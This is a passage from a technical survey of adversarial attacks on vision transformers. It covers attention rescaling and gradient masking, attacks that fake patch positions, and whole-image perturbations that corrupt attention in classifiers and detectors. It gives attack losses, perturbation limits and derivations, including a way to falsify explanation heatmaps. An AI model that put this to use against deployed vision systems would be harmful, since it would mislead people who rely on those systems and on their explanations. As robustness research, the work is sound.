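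Rescaling is harmless at the output because multiplying all the label scores by the same positive number never changes which is largest, as Croce and Hein point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). The attacker can therefore rescale them freely and still be attacking the same classifier. Multiplying attention scores, however, changes what every token receives, so the analogy with Yu and Xu's method fails here.

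### Underflow, saturation or a weaker model

Underflow in an attention block removes very little of the gradient. At a gap of 104, the exact derivative through the second key's weight is already about $10^{-45}$ before rounding turns it into zero. The gradients through the values and through the path that bypasses attention remain, and either would be far larger than the lost term. A gap of 50 doesn't cause underflow, but the derivative is still only about $10^{-22}$, which is just as useless to the attacker. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, call underflow in this form of the softmax harmless, because the lost term would have been added to 1. They were analysing the softmax's value, but the same argument applies to a gradient with other, much larger terms.

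At the output, by contrast, all the terms can shrink together. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, so it takes a full step even when the gradient is $10^{-40}$, but no step when it is zero. Underflow at the output can therefore stop an attack, which explains the 39-point error on Neural level sets. Jain and Dutta report no effect close to that size, even on a model where the gaps should be large. They also tested AAS on an ordinarily trained ViT-B/16, attacking one 8-by-8-pixel region. AAS lowered robust accuracy from 71.36% to 69.12% under Sparse Patch-Fool and from 74.98% to 70.52% under Gu and colleagues' attack.

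A stronger attack after rescaling isn't evidence of underflow. One of the CNNs that Yu and Xu tested had gaps below 1, yet rescaling its label scores still lowered its measured robust accuracy from 61.43% to 53.85%. They attribute such gains to ordinary rounding errors.

Saturation, which Lovisotto and colleagues blamed, fits the results better. For a query with only two keys whose scores differ by 100, the derivative of an attention weight with respect to the original score, after scaling by $\lambda$, is $\lambda a(1-a)$, where $a = 1/(1+e^{-100\lambda})$. Reducing $\lambda$ brings the softmax out of saturation but also reduces the factor $\lambda$ in the derivative, so the derivative is largest at an intermediate value. The table compares this calculation with Jain and Dutta's results, in percent, for the same scaling factor in every block.

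| Factor | Derivative at a gap of 100 | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-100 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | practically 0 | 85.71 | 66.78 | 61.03 | 31.78 |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 87.43 | 61.10 | 62.47 | 30.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.000005 | 87.22 | 60.87 | 62.04 | 28.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 87.01 | 59.43 | 61.79 | 28.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 86.79 | 60.14 | 61.42 | 27.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000025 | 86.23 | 60.23 | 61.13 | 28.45 |

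On CIFAR-10, the order of the derivatives matches the order of the attacks. The match on CIFAR-100 is looser, and a real model has many different gaps, so this is only suggestive. If underflow were the explanation instead, a factor of 0.1 should bring nearly the whole benefit, because it reduces even a gap of 1,000 to 100, which is below the 32-bit threshold. It brings only 0.23 of the 1.67 points on CIFAR-10, but 1.89 of the 2.25 on CIFAR-100, which is closer to the prediction. If the attacks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a gap of 100 would still underflow, so the prediction would no longer follow.

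In the last row, a factor of 0.0001 shrinks a gap of 1,000 to 0.1, so the favoured key gets only about 1.1 times the weight of the next one. Attention is then almost a plain average, whatever the image. Surprisingly, clean accuracy falls by only 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, without any retraining.

Adversarial training may already have left attention nearly uniform in most heads. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds this in a simplified ViT. Attention concentrated on the one informative patch when training perturbations were small, but stayed nearly uniform when they were five times as large. The results for a factor of 10 also support this explanation. Multiplying the scores hardly changes a saturated head, but here it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 5.7, which means many heads can't have been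 saturated before scaling.

Robust attention isn't always uniform, though. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* compared the last block of a robust DeiT-S with that of a plain one. The robust model's heads attended to different parts and objects in the image, while the plain model's heads were mostly sparse and similar. In Jain and Dutta's table, clean accuracy also keeps falling between scaling factors of 0.01 and 0.0001. This could only happen if some heads were still far from uniform at 0.01, which requires logit gaps of at least several tens.

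Most likely, then, a few of the model's heads have very large gaps and the classifier barely depends on them. Whether or not this is right, we can infer little about the attacked models from the plotted gaps, because those come from models trained in the ordinary way.

It also makes a third explanation plausible, that rescaling weakens the model. Adversarial training tunes the weights to one set of factors, and changing those factors could reduce robustness with little effect on clean accuracy. At a factor of 0.0001 the attacker has almost no attention left to redirect, yet robust accuracy is 0.9 points below the original. I think saturation and a weaker model both contribute, but these experiments can't separate them. Running AutoAttack on the model before and after rescaling would measure any real loss of robustness, and running PGD on the original in 64-bit arithmetic would test for underflow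 directly. Yu and Xu tried higher precision on a CNN with gaps below 10, and PGD's results hardly changed.

### Rescaling during training

Jain and Dutta's training method, AAS-AT, makes the factors part of the model, which avoids the problem of comparing two models. It uses ordinary adversarial training, except that every few epochs (passes through the training data) it updates the factors instead of the weights. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three adversarial training methods. PGD-AT trains on images attacked with PGD, TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, and AWP perturbs the weights during training.

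| Training | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | PGD-100, with AAS-AT | AutoAttack, with AAS-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 59.12 | 53.14 | 58.12 | 56.61 |
| TRADES | 60.12 | 54.03 | 59.01 | 57.34 |
| TRADES and AWP | 60.48 | 56.03 | 59.78 | 57.73 |

Across six recipes, AAS-AT raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.3 to 3.5 points. On ImageNet-100 it added about 1.5 points to both PGD-AT and TRADES. Training took about 1% longer. Three runs with TRADES on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so the improvement isn't noise.

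These figures are also the best evidence that PGD overestimates the robustness of such ViTs. AutoAttack, which includes a search that uses no gradients, beats PGD-100 by 6 points on the ordinary PGD-AT model without any rescaling. With AAS-AT the difference shrinks to 1.5 points. But part of the difference may be common to all networks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists a difference of 2.1 points for a CNN trained with TRADES, compared with 6.1 for Jain and Dutta's ViT. With MART, another training recipe, the difference is 5.3 points for a CNN and 5.0 for the ViT.

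Jain and Dutta found a further sign of masking when they increased the perturbation limit. An attacker who can change every colour value by 100 grey levels should almost always succeed, but 20 steps of PGD never reduced the PGD-AT model's accuracy to zero. The accuracy of the model trained with AAS-AT reached zero at 65 levels. After rescaling, both models reached zero at around 60.

Given the improvement under AutoAttack, the scale of attention probably matters during training, but underflow need not be the reason. Smaller scores would also reduce saturation, and changing the factors periodically might regularise training, much as AWP does by perturbing the weights. On CIFAR-10, AAS-AT adds 3.3 points to TRADES alone but only 1.7 to TRADES with AWP, as expected if AAS-AT and AWP have overlapping effects. On CIFAR-100, however, it adds slightly more with AWP than without.

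No independent replication or direct challenge seems to have appeared. Later work on rounding errors has concentrated on the output softmax, and one study found the problem in models where the conjecture would least predict it. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained three CNNs and two transformers, among other models, to recognise filled-in bubbles on ballots. They report that standard white-box attacks failed on the CNNs because numerical instability reduced the gradients to zero, even though those models had not been trained to resist attack. The attacks worked again with a loss based on differences between label scores.

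## Attacks on position embeddings: PE-Attack

The attacks described so far mislead a ViT about what an image patch shows or change how much attention the patch receives. An attacker could also try to mislead the model about where each patch lies. *PE-Attack* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack designed to do this, but few other papers have tried, and there is much less evidence than for attacks on patches and attention. Most of it comes from experiments that removed or scrambled position information without an adversary. Some of these suggest that position embeddings protect a ViT more than they expose it.

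### What a shuffled image does to the model

A short calculation shows why a ViT without position embeddings can't tell a shuffled image from the original. Let $\Pi$ be a matrix that reorders the image patches and leaves the class token at the front. Shuffling the image reorders the queries, keys and values in the same way, so an attention head computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi\mathbf{q}\,(\Pi\mathbf{k})^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi\mathbf{v} = \Pi\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi^\top\Pi\,\mathbf{v} = \Pi\,A\mathbf{v},$$

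because $\Pi^\top\Pi$ is the identity. Every token receives what it would have received before the shuffle. Layer normalisation and the MLP treat each token separately, so the same is true after every layer, and the class token ends up with exactly the same content.

With position embeddings, a patch that moves from place $i$ to place $j$ gets $\mathbf{e}_j$ instead of $\mathbf{e}_i$, and the output changes. In *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) shuffled a growing share of the patches at test time and found that the accuracy of ViT-S, DeiT-S and Swin-T fell steeply. They also trained models with 3% of the patches shuffled and gave those patches a shared "unknown" position embedding. After this training, DeiT-S lost accuracy more slowly as more patches were shuffled, and its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 79.8% to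 80.5%. A ViT evidently doesn't need to depend on exact positions as heavily as ordinary training makes it.

### Four terms in one attention score

Position enters the first layer's attention scores through a product of sums. Write $\mathbf{c}_i = \mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E}$ for the content of image patch $i$, and $M = W_QW_K^\top$ for the combined query and key projections. Without layer normalisation and bias terms, the score of query $i$ and key $j$ is

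$$s_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{c}_i+\mathbf{e}_i)M(\mathbf{c}_j+\mathbf{e}_j)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_iM\mathbf{c}_j^\top + \mathbf{c}_iM\mathbf{e}_j^\top + \mathbf{e}_iM\mathbf{c}_j^\top + \mathbf{e}_iM\mathbf{e}_j^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

The four terms compare content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. The last is the same for every image, so no change to the pixels can alter it. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the pixels of patch $j$, every other query's score for that patch changes by

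$$\Delta s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_iM(\delta\mathbf{E})^\top + \mathbf{e}_iM(\delta\mathbf{E})^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

An attacker can therefore raise a key's scores by matching the positions of the queries as well as their content. The positions don't depend on the image, so the attacker could prepare that part of the change in advance, which might suit a patch meant to work on many images.

Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on both content and position. Suppose the two are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The model then divides their sum by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If the attacker makes the content seven times as strong, the divisor becomes $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, and the position's part of the token shrinks to a fifth of its former size. An attacker might therefore hide a patch's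 position by giving the patch extreme pixel values, without making it imitate another position.

### Imitating another position with pixels

To make the patch at place $i$ look as if it lay at place $j$, the attacker needs $\delta\mathbf{E} = \mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_i$. In ViT-B/16, where $\mathbf{E}$ is square, the only solution for an invertible $\mathbf{E}$ is

$$\delta = (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_i)\mathbf{E}^{-1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (\mathbf{x}_p^i+\delta)\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{e}_j.$$

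This is exact even with layer normalisation, because the later layers receive only the finished token. An attacker could use the same method to give every patch the position embedding of another patch. The model would then process the same tokens as for a shuffled image, while a person would see the original photograph with a perturbation over it.

How visible the perturbation would be depends on the singular values of $\mathbf{E}$, the factors by which it stretches pixel patterns in 768 perpendicular directions. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest and $\sigma_{\min}$ the smallest, then

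$$\frac{\|\mathbf{e}_j-\mathbf{e}_i\|_2}{\sigma_{\max}} \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{\|\mathbf{e}_j-\mathbf{e}_i\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two position embeddings are a distance of 1 apart. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 2, the pixel change has a length of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over 768 colour values, that is 0.018 each, or between four and five grey levels. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.01, the upper limit is 100, which is impossible to reach because no change to an image patch can be longer than $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7.

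The same limit applies in each direction. Along a direction that $\mathbf{E}$ stretches by $\sigma_r$, an attacker who can change the patch freely can move the token by at most $27.7\sigma_r$, and one who can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels can move it by at most $0.87\sigma_r$. In practice the maximum is usually smaller, because a pixel that is already white can't get any brighter.

Trained patch embeddings may well be close to singular, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are so alike that training puts little pressure on $\mathbf{E}$ to preserve every fine pattern. The inverse would then multiply some parts of $\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_i$ by very large factors. An attacker could leave those parts out and imitate the position only approximately, or choose a neighbouring position, whose embedding is more similar, though imitating it probably does less harm.

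Whether pixel changes can produce a given shift exactly also depends on the model's token size. Tokens in DeiT-Ti have 192 entries, so if $\mathbf{E}$ has full rank, infinitely many pixel changes produce any given shift, and the attacker can pick the shortest. Tokens in ViT-L/16 have 1,024 entries, and pixel changes cannot produce most shifts exactly.

Even where a change to the pixels can imitate a change in position, it may not be the most effective attack. An ordinary attack under the same limit searches over every allowed change, including those that imitate a position, so the best position attack can't beat the best attack overall. At most, a loss aimed at position could guide the search to changes that PGD tends to miss, as Attention-Fool's loss on the attention scores did. The singular values of a public model's $\mathbf{E}$ would be easy to compute and would show how small a pixel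 change could imitate a shuffle.

### What PE-Attack adds

The abstract of *PE-Attack* describes a set of "input infection techniques" that exploit position embeddings in the transformer and its variants, and an evasion attack that gives the model incorrect positional information. Gao and colleagues tested their methods on computer vision, natural language processing and time-series analysis, and concluded that the weakness "could be universal and transferable".

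The abstract gives no success rates or perturbation limits, so it cannot be used to rank PE-Attack against Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool. It also does not state what access the evasion attack requires. The attack is a practical threat if the attacker supplies false positions only by changing the input, but if the attacker writes false embeddings into the running model, it only tests how much the model relies on position.

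The three kinds of data also give an attacker different options. Time series values are continuous, so the derivation for pixels also applies to models that embed them linearly. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't add a chosen vector to one, but can insert a word and move every later word by one place. An image with a fixed grid has no close equivalent to this. Successful attacks on all three kinds of data could therefore reflect several weaknesses rather than one.

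PE-Attack doesn't seem to have received as much scrutiny as attacks on patches or attention. Separate groups have run patch attacks on the same DeiT models and reported robust accuracy for each model. Studies of attention attacks have compared rival losses and included a test in which restoring one token reversed most of the damage.

*APRIL* (2021) also calls the learned position embedding a weak spot, but for privacy. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their images. Since the model adds $\mathbf{e}_i$ directly to token $i$, the loss for a single image has the same gradient with respect to both. Sharing the gradient of the position embeddings therefore exposes the gradients of the tokens, which an attacker can use to reconstruct the image. A fixed position embedding was an effective defence. The attack reveals training images and doesn't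 cause misclassification, so it isn't evidence that evasion attacks like PE-Attack work.

### Scrambling positions inside a trained model

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test of false positions on images. They studied four pretrained ViT-B models with learned position embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens entering the third block. This network represents each token as a combination of a few features from a set of 3,840. About 20 of these features encoded position, and most of those responded to a band of one or two rows or columns.

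In one of the models, a simple classifier could identify a patch's exact position from its token 99.7% of the time. Setting the position features to zero reduced this to 22.9%, while removing an equal number of random features reduced it only to 99.1%.

They then moved the position features from patch to patch while leaving the image unchanged. ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points. The model clearly uses these features, but the drop is moderate for an intervention that gives false positions to the whole grid. Patch-Fool, even without its attention loss, lowers DeiT-B's accuracy by almost 60 points by rewriting a single image patch.

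The comparison probably understates what false positions can do. The autoencoder missed some of the position information, and two blocks had already used the correct positions before the scrambling began. The researchers also permuted the features without searching for the most harmful permutation. However, they edited the tokens directly, and it might be impossible to produce the same change through an image's pixels.

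Many newer models have no position embedding to imitate. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which leave the tokens alone and rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles set by each patch's row and column. If $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the offset between two patches, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\,R_{j-i}\,\mathbf{k}_j^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}.$$

An attacker can still change the content of the query or key to try to cancel the rotation. But the required change differs between heads and layers, so no single shift of the input token has the same effect as $\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}_i$.

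RoPE models can also recover position information. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the last six, the models rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. This ability might help the models repair an early disturbance, but the experiment involved no attack on the image.

### Training without position embeddings

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, found that removing position embeddings made a ViT easier to fool, which suggests that the embeddings are not a major weakness. They trained DeiT-Ti with different ways of encoding position and attacked each version with perturbations of at most one grey level. The table gives accuracy in percent.

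| Position encoding | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| Learned, absolute | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 |
| Sinusoidal, absolute | 72.0 | 21.9 | 5.9 |
| Learned, relative | 71.8 | 22.3 | 6.1 |
| Computed from the input | 72.4 | 21.5 | 5.3 |

The lower clean accuracy of the version without position information doesn't explain the difference, because under FGSM it kept only 23% of that accuracy, while the version with learned absolute embeddings kept 31% of its own. Mao and colleagues think position helps a model learn shapes, which survive changes of texture better. In line with this, removing position information cut accuracy on a set of sketches from 20.3% to 12.0%.

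The last row is more relevant to position attacks because the model computes the position signal from the image itself, so an attacker can change it through the pixels. This version had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest robust accuracy of the four that encode position. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower robustness to the signal's dependence on the input. That is plausible, but the gap to learned absolute embeddings is less than a point under either attack.

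They also tried to keep position out of the attacker's reach. Their position-aware attention scaling replaces the position embedding with a learned matrix $W_p$ that has one multiplier for every pair of positions:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^\top \odot \frac{W_p}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right).$$

An attacker can't change $W_p$ by altering pixels, and a small multiplier weakens a match between two places that rarely need to exchange information. But the attacker still controls the content score that $W_p$ multiplies. On a small version of the model, the method raised robust accuracy under FGSM by only 0.2 to 0.6 points over ordinary position embeddings in the same blocks. Separating position from content evidently does little to protect the model from small perturbations.

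*Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary image damage. Mannes trained ViTs with about 22 million weights on ImageNet-100, using learned, sinusoidal, rotary or no position encoding. Under severe JPEG compression, the models without position encoding lost a much larger share of their accuracy than those with it. They also lost more under blur, but the gap was smaller.

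Another version had position embeddings but received its patches in a new random order at every training step, and it was about as fragile as the models without position embeddings. This suggests that the embeddings help only if each one consistently stands for the same place. However, this model also could not learn how the parts of an object fit together, so its fragility may come from that rather than from the embeddings themselves.

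Both studies' results count against the idea that position embeddings are the main reason ViTs are easy to fool. But neither study tested adversarial patches or attacks on position embeddings. The results also don't rule out a model that benefits from position embeddings overall and is still vulnerable to attacks on them.

### A theorem that points the other way

*Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2025) concludes that position embeddings make transformers more vulnerable. It analyses a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no layer normalisation, so the four-term expansion is exact. The transformer's input is a list of $t$ worked examples of a linear relation, each with $d$ input values and an output, followed by a new input whose output it must predict. The attacker may change the inputs by a total length of at most $\varepsilon$.

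Their theorem concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. They bound it through adversarial Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise while under attack. With $m$ training prompts, and leaving aside a common factor that also grows with the attack, trainable position embeddings raise the bound by about

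$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} \approx \frac{C_{PE}\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{adv}} \approx \frac{C_{PE}(\sqrt{d}+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The constant $C_{PE}$ is an assumed limit on how far the position embeddings can change the model's linear rule. The term with $\varepsilon$ is the extra penalty under attack. In the simulation that compares attacked models with and without position embeddings, $d$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so this term adds less than 1% to the penalty from position embeddings.

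A larger upper bound also doesn't prove a larger gap. He and Xing obtain the bound for models with position embeddings by adding a positive term to the bound for models without them, so it is larger by construction. Their simulations are better evidence. Averaged over six runs, the gap was larger with trainable position embeddings at every list length, with or without an attack. With RoPE, which has no trainable position parameters, the gap was about the same as with no position encoding. This suggests that the additional parameters cause the larger gap, rather than the position information.

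The task also explains much of the conflict with Mao and colleagues' results. The order of the examples does not affect the right answer in linear regression, so position embeddings can only give the model something irrelevant to fit. In a photograph, position is informative. A model with a larger generalisation gap can also have a lower loss under attack if its training loss is low enough. He and Xing leave deeper transformers and more complicated tasks to future work, so the theorem provides little information about a 12-layer ViT.

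### False positions as a training method

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdPE*, used an adversary to improve a model rather than break it. They started from masked-image pretraining, in which a ViT learns without labels by reconstructing hidden image patches from visible ones. Their adversary adds a vector $\mathbf{a}$ to the position embeddings $\mathbf{p}$ of the hidden patches, the set $\mathbb{M}$, to make reconstruction harder:

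$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\mathbf{a}\|_q \le \epsilon} L\left(\{\mathbf{p}_{x_i,y_i} + \mathbf{a} \mid i \in \mathbb{M}\};\,\theta\right).$$

A second version shifts the coordinates instead, replacing $\mathbf{p}_{x_i,y_i}$ with $\mathbf{p}_{x_i+\delta_x,\,y_i+\delta_y}$, so the adversary chooses only two numbers, $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$. Both versions are meant to stop the model from filling in a hidden patch by copying its neighbours.

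After fine-tuning on labelled images, ViT-B reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for the standard pretraining method. Only about a quarter of that gain came from the adversary. A new way of cropping the images raised accuracy to 83.9%, relative position embeddings raised it to 84.17%, and the coordinate version of the adversary raised it to 84.36%. Perturbing pixels with FGSM during pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so perturbing positions was still more useful.

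This training may not protect the model against PE-Attack, even though the model learns to cope with positions that an adversary has chosen. The adversary moved only the hidden patches, all by the same vector or offset, whereas an attacker could give each visible patch a different false position. Wang and colleagues measured performance on ordinary images and did not attack the finished models.

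## Faint whole-image perturbations that corrupt attention in classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool overwrite one region of an image and try to make every query attend to it. An attacker who may faintly change the whole image can instead alter every query and key slightly, to pursue other aims such as spreading attention evenly or sending it to the wrong places. Three recent attacks of this kind target image classifiers, object detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. All three cause many errors, but it is hard to tell whether the disturbed attention is responsible, because the same pixel changes also affect everything else the model computes.

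### Spreading attention and falsifying the heatmap

Zheng, Li and Liu introduced A-SAGE in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (AAAI 2026). The attack tries to make a ViT misclassify an image and to falsify its explanation heatmap, which shows how much each image patch contributed to the decision. People use these heatmaps to check whether a model relied on the right object.

The first of A-SAGE's three loss terms uses attention entropy, which measures how widely a query spreads its attention:

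$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij}.$$

With 197 tokens, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one key receives all the attention, to about 7.6 bits, when all keys receive equal shares. It is about 0.8 bits in the earlier example, where one key scores 8 and the other 196 score 0. The loss term $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the negative of the average entropy over all layers, heads and queries, so minimising it spreads attention out.

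The second term changes the heatmap. A-SAGE uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a label's score backwards through the network and divides it among the image patches. The attacker computes the heatmap of the clean image, marks the most relevant patches as key patches and treats the rest as background. If $R(p)$ is the relevance of patch $p$ in the attacked image, the term is

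$$L_{\text{LRP}} = \text{mean}_{p \in \text{key}}\, R(p) - \text{mean}_{p \in \text{background}}\, R(p).$$

The third term lowers the true label's score $z_y$, its probability $p_y$, and its lead over the most probable wrong label:

$$L_{\text{class}} = w_1 z_y + w_2\, p_y + w_3\Big(p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j\Big).$$

The attacker minimises $L_{\text{class}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{LRP}}$ with 12 steps of PGD and may change each colour value by at most 16 grey levels.

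Zheng and colleagues made 1,000 attacked images on each of four surrogate models and tested them on other models. The images made on CaiT-S, a deeper relative of DeiT, fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time, DeiT-B 91.2% and ResNet-50 49.7%. The table averages the published success rates over the seven ViTs that the attacker had not used. PNA is the attack that drops the attention gradient, and FDAP is a 2024 attack on a ViT's internal features.

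| Surrogate | A-SAGE, unseen ViTs | FDAP, unseen ViTs | PNA, unseen ViTs | A-SAGE, ResNet-50 | FDAP, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | 86.9 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 49.7 | 40.4 |
| DeiT-Dis | 80.6 | 53.8 | 42.1 | 43.8 | 45.4 |
| ConViT-B | 69.2 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 47.9 | 21.6 | 37.1 |

A-SAGE's headline figures come from the surrogate model that gives it the best results. When the surrogate is ViT-B/16, A-SAGE does worse than both older attacks, and it beats FDAP on ResNet-50 only when the surrogate is CaiT-S.

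### How much the entropy term adds

Zheng and colleagues also removed the attention and heatmap terms in turn, using DeiT-Dis, a version of DeiT-B that also learned from another network's outputs:

| Loss terms | ViTs | CNNs | MLP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 75.97 | 30.62 | 59.78 |
| Classification and entropy | 79.92 | 36.50 | 64.55 |
| Classification and heatmap | 80.04 | 36.85 | 64.95 |
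| All three | 83.01 | 39.90 | 68.20 |

The ViT average of 83.01% matches the main results only if it includes the surrogate, which A-SAGE fooled every time. Calculated the same way, FDAP's average is 59.5%. The classification loss alone therefore beats FDAP by 16 points, and the other two terms add only 7. Most of A-SAGE's lead must come from something unrelated to attention, perhaps the form of the classification loss or the optimisation settings.

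The entropy and heatmap terms also help by almost the same amount, although only one of them aims to spread attention. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the entropy term stops the attack from overfitting to the surrogate. If so, any reasonable second objective might help in the same way, and spread-out attention needn't be the cause of the errors on other models.

The entropy term may also be a weak way to spread attention, because it acts after the softmax. The derivative of entropy with respect to one key's score is

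$$\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = -a_{ij}\left(\log_2 a_{ij} + H_i\right).$$

In the example with one key at 8, lowering that key's score raises entropy by about 0.67 bits per unit. If the key scores 12, the rate is only about 0.02 bits per unit, so heads that concentrate very strongly give the attacker little gradient. The derivative is also zero when attention is already even. That fits Zheng and colleagues' guess that ViT-B/16 is a poor surrogate because its attention is more spread out to begin with.

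The cosine similarity between the heatmaps of the clean and attacked images clusters around zero, so the attack replaces the original explanation with an unrelated one. The paper also makes the larger claim that the new heatmap plausibly justifies the wrong label, but its evidence for this is a set of examples, such as an espresso classified as eggnog with a heatmap that highlights the froth.

Nothing in the loss would reliably produce such a match. The loss computes relevance for the true label throughout, whereas someone checking a prediction would normally ask for the heatmap of the predicted label. A fair test would show people heatmaps from A-SAGE and from an ordinary attack, without telling them which is which, and ask how convincing each one is.

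### Giving a detector's attention a target

The attack in *Corrupting Attention* targets only attention scores in the encoder of a detection transformer and uses no classification or detection loss. Attention-Fool had attacked DETR's encoder with a visible adversarial patch, while this attack changes every colour value by at most 8 grey levels.

The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the boxes predicted with a confidence above 0.5. The tokens inside those boxes form the set $\mathcal{O}$. For each of them, the attacker takes the row of attention scores in the last encoder layer and works out a corrupted target row $s^*$. PGD then searches for pixels that bring the actual scores close to the target:

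$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \frac{1}{n_h|\mathcal{O}|S}\sum_{h}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}}\sum_{j}\left(s_{ij}^{(h)}(\mathbf{x}+\delta) - s_{ij}^{*(h)}\right)^2.$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of heads and $S$ the number of tokens. The attacker starts from random noise within the limit and takes ten steps of 2 grey levels each, while the target stays fixed.

The researchers tried four targets. Dispersion sets every score to zero, so that attention is even. Re-ranking reverses the order of the scores. Peak suppression gives the highest score to the least-attended key and the lowest score to all the others. Permutation shuffles the scores at random. The second column shows what each target would do to a row of four scores. The last two columns give mAP, the measure of detection accuracy, on 5,000 photographs.

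| Target | Row that was 8, 4, 2, 0 | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8, 4, 2, 0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, same limit | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 0, 4, 6, 8 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | for example 2, 8, 0, 4 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

DINO here is a detector, unrelated to the self-supervised ViT of the same name. It uses deformable attention, so the attack changes the scores of each query's few predicted locations. Dispersion is the strongest target on DETR but only the third strongest on DINO. This may be because an even average over a few locations chosen for a query is still fairly informative, unlike an even average over the whole image.

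### Whether attention is the best target

The researchers compared dispersion with AFOG, an attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) that targets the detector's predicted boxes and labels. AFOG's "attention" is a learned map of where in the image to make the perturbation stronger, not the detector's self-attention. With the same limit and number of steps, dispersion beat AFOG on seven of eight detectors.

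That comparison leaves out AFOG-V, a variant in the same AFOG paper designed to make the detector detect no objects. The table gives mAP for all three attacks.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO-R50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO-ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO-Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
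| DINO-InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO-FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO-EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

AFOG-V does better than dispersion on all six DINO detectors. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L (1.44 to 2.4), but the researchers give no re-ranking results for the other five. Attacking attention therefore has a clear advantage on DETR, but it is uncertain whether this holds for detectors with deformable attention.

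### Why four different targets all work

*Corrupting Attention* concludes that the weakness lies in the structure of attention itself, since disturbing it in four quite different ways makes detection collapse. The results do rule out the narrower explanation that a detector fails only when attention becomes uniform. Detection also collapses under permutation, which keeps the shape of the distribution, and under peak suppression, which makes it sharper.

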